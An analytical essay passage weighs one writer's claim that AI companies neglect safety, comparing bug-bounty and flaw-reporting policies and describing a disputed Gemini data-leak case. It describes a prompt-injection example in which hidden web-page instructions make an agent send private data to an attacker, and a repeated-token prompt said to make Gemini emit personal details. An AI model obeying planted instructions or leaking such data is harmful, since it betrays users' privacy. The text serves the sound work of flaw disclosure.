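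The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from handling reports poorly to not caring about safety, because rules written for ordinary software could produce the same result. An ordinary bug usually reappears when someone repeats the same steps, and an engineer can fix the faulty lines of code. A model's answer varies between tries, and the fault may not be in any particular line. Piao and colleagues found that five companies excluded some AI flaws because outsiders couldn't reproduce them reliably, and eight because the reporter couldn't show enough impact. Under such rules, a company can turn away a report of a real fault even if its staff care a great deal about safety.

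Another explanation is overload, which fits the trillion-dollar company whose AI team was too busy with its latest release. But overload doesn't fully answer Pesce's charge, because managers decide when to release a model and how many people will deal with its faults. A company that keeps releasing models faster than its staff can fix them is putting speed ahead of reliability, however conscientious the staff may be. That is the most defensible version of Pesce's charge, but one refused report can't show that the company regularly behaved this way.

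Indifference would explain why Mistral and the startup didn't reply, though the messages to Mistral may never have reached anyone who understood them. But when ChatGPT wrote gibberish in February 2024, OpenAI found the fault and restored normal service within a day, which is evidence against indifference as a general explanation. Companies may well care much more about broken output when many customers notice it than when one person reports it.

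Five companies are also too few to support a claim about "everyone". Even if Pesce had chosen them at random, two of the five not replying would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with anywhere from about 5% to 85% of AI companies ignoring such reports. But he chose companies whose products he had tried, and contacted them about one fault over roughly a week.

### Which kind of safety?

"Safety" can mean that a product works reliably, that attackers can't use it to harm people, or that people can keep a very powerful AI under control. Pesce's evidence directly concerns reliability, because a tool he was paying for stopped working on a normal task. He never showed that the prompt affected anyone else, so his evidence is only partly relevant to security.

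Pesce's evidence has almost no bearing on whether companies can control their AI systems. A chatbot that produces gibberish has failed at its task, which is very different from a capable system pursuing a goal its makers don't want. Pesce wasn't warning about such systems. In the same interview he said there was "no indication" of a path from language models or the transformer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can match people at almost any intellectual task. He doubted that the term meant much, because people have no agreed definition of intelligence even for themselves. He said early AI researchers had settled on chess because they all played it.

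A company that mishandles a report of gibberish could also mishandle a report of something dangerous, so someone who expects very powerful AI might still take Pesce's story as a warning. But companies don't treat the two kinds of report alike. In August 2024, according to Axios, Anthropic was preparing to pay invited researchers for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model past its safety rules on many subjects. At the time, hardly anyone had a process for reporting gibberish.

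### Where would the report go now?

Companies have written many more rules for AI flaws since 2024. Judging by the published rules, Pesce's prompt would still fall outside most of them.

| Company | Reward for nonsense alone? | Reward if the prompt also disrupted the service for others? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Very unlikely | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Very unlikely | No |
| Anthropic | No | No |
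| Google | No | Yes, if the disruption was persistent |
| Mistral | Very unlikely | Unclear |

OpenAI's newest programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, sounds the most promising. It opened on 25 March and accepts some problems that are not security vulnerabilities, but it excludes jailbreaks, for which OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes (OpenAI, 2026). One of its three categories concerns agents, AI products that act for a user, for instance by browsing the web. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page so that a visitor's agent sends the visitor's private data to the attacker. Such a trick must work at least half the time to qualify. The programme also accepts reports of leaks of OpenAI's confidential information and of ways around its account restrictions.

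OpenAI considers other flaws case by case, and may reward one that offers "direct paths to user harm" and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Pesce's prompt would probably meet neither condition, because nonsense on a screen rarely harms the person reading it, and he couldn't recommend a specific repair without knowing the cause. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, an attacker must also be able to abuse the flaw to cause material harm, and OpenAI won't pay for "general product improvements". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a top reward of $7,500 for serious problems that researchers can reproduce consistently.

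A version of the prompt that took ChatGPT down for other people would be harder to classify. OpenAI's (2025) policy on adding flaws to CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, covers threats to the availability of its systems but excludes the behaviour and content of its models. Both the coverage and the exclusion would apply to this prompt, and the policy doesn't settle which takes priority. Even if OpenAI accepted a report of the flaw, it generally doesn't give catalogue numbers to faults on its own servers.

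Microsoft now classifies security flaws and content problems separately. Among attacks that manipulate an AI's answers, it gives its highest ratings to those that steal another user's data or take privileged actions in that user's name. For content problems, it decides only whether to investigate. The content categories include hate speech, election falsehoods and help with chemical weapons, but not nonsense. However, Microsoft acknowledges that "system malfunctions" can cause bad content, calls its list incomplete and reserves the right to classify new problems as it sees fit. Pesce therefore has a somewhat better argument than he had in 2024, though Microsoft would have to interpret its rules generously to accept it.

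Anthropic's Claude was the one chatbot that didn't fail, but the company's bounty rules would offer Pesce little. The rules, published in May 2026, cover Anthropic's infrastructure and code. They exclude denial of service and anything its models write, including hallucinations. Anthropic has a separate email address for "safety issues, jailbreaks, or similar concerns", but it is unclear whether these include gibberish.

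The same rules forbid researchers to disrupt Anthropic's service while testing it. That is sensible, but a similar ban at another company would make it hard for someone like Pesce to prove his case. A security team will call the prompt an ordinary bug unless he can show that it affects other users, and to show that, he might have to cause the disruption he is warning about.

Google offers the clearest route for reporting the danger Pesce feared. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's October 2025 AI bounty covers persistent denial of service, though one slow reply would presumably not count. Google directs content problems to the feedback tools inside its products because it doesn't think a bounty is the right way to handle them. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* gives hallucinations as an example of what the bounty excludes.

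Mistral AI now gives the clearest instructions for reporting a problem like Pesce's. Its contact page has a form for security vulnerabilities and directs "general bugs" to ordinary customer support. Pesce would at least know where to write, but support staff might not pass a strange prompt to the engineers.

### The Gemini dispute of June 2026

A later dispute with Google resembles Pesce's case. In *Training Data Vomit* (2026), an article on the AI developer site Hugging Face, a researcher reports a fault he found in Gemini, Google's chatbot. He asked the version built into Google Search to print the letter A 1.5 million times and then tell ten jokes. He writes that it instead produced computer code, a stranger's personal blog post, and real names and email addresses. He reports the same failure in dozens of sessions and shows 20 screenshots with personal details removed. A request for ten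 million letters did not cause the failure.

Pesce says that Google closed his report as "Intended Behavior" because he had described no clear attack. He says it also warned him that going outside its official channels could get him banned from the programme. Later the prompt stopped working. He takes this as proof that Google had accepted that the behaviour was a flaw, since "the patch defines the bug".

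The basic failure is plausible, because Yona and colleagues had already shown that long runs of one token can make a model produce unrelated text. Pesce's claim that this text must have come from the training data is less well supported. He argues that a model couldn't invent working code or a coherent diary entry, but models regularly invent both, and GPT-4 was writing new functions for him in 2024. To prove a leak, he would have to match the output to an original text.

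The timing is also unclear, because Pesce writes both that Google fixed the fault "almost immediately" and that the improvement came gradually. The article includes a timeline that he labels as satire, and he wrote parts of it with Gemini's help. So the article can't establish that his report caused the change.

If Gemini did reveal private information about real users, "intended behaviour" was a poor answer, and Google's own bounty covers leaks of sensitive data. If it repeated public web pages or made the text up, Google had better grounds for refusing a reward. A fix wouldn't prove that the fault was a vulnerability, because companies also fix bugs that aren't. If Google did act on Pesce's report, it cared enough about the fault to fix it but treated him badly, and his phrase "don't care" doesn't distinguish between the two.

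### One report for several companies

Pesce also had to repeat his search at every company. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic still asks people who find a shared flaw to report it separately to each affected organisation.

In April 2025, Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* described a proposal to change this. In the paper "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough", Shayne Longpre of MIT and his colleagues recommended a standard form for reporting AI flaws and legal protection for people who look for them in good faith. They also wanted a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports between companies and track what developers did about them. Ruth Appel, another lead author, explained that flaws are often "transferable" between systems with similar training data or designs. That describes Pesce's case well, whichever similarity caused it.

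Longpre and colleagues then studied 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, whose forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. They found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know which reporting routes existed, so Pesce's difficulty in finding the right person wasn't just due to inexperience.

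Their answer is FLARE-AI, an online form that accepts any kind of flaw. It asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which it directs to the authorities instead. Pesce could have answered no, yes and no without deciding whether he had found a bug or a vulnerability. The form has six required fields, and the software suggests which companies and public bodies should get the report. The form can also record the model, its version and how the user accessed it, details that developers said they need and that Pesce's public account lacks.

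The system is still at an early stage. In July, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) called it a demo and said it delivered reports to only a few organisations. In August, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argued that researchers who discover jailbreaks still have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies.

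Sharing dangerous prompts more widely would also make leaks more likely, which worried Pesce. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally and by letting senders choose who receives them, but it can't eliminate it. A better reporting form also can't make anyone respond, as the startup's silence showed.
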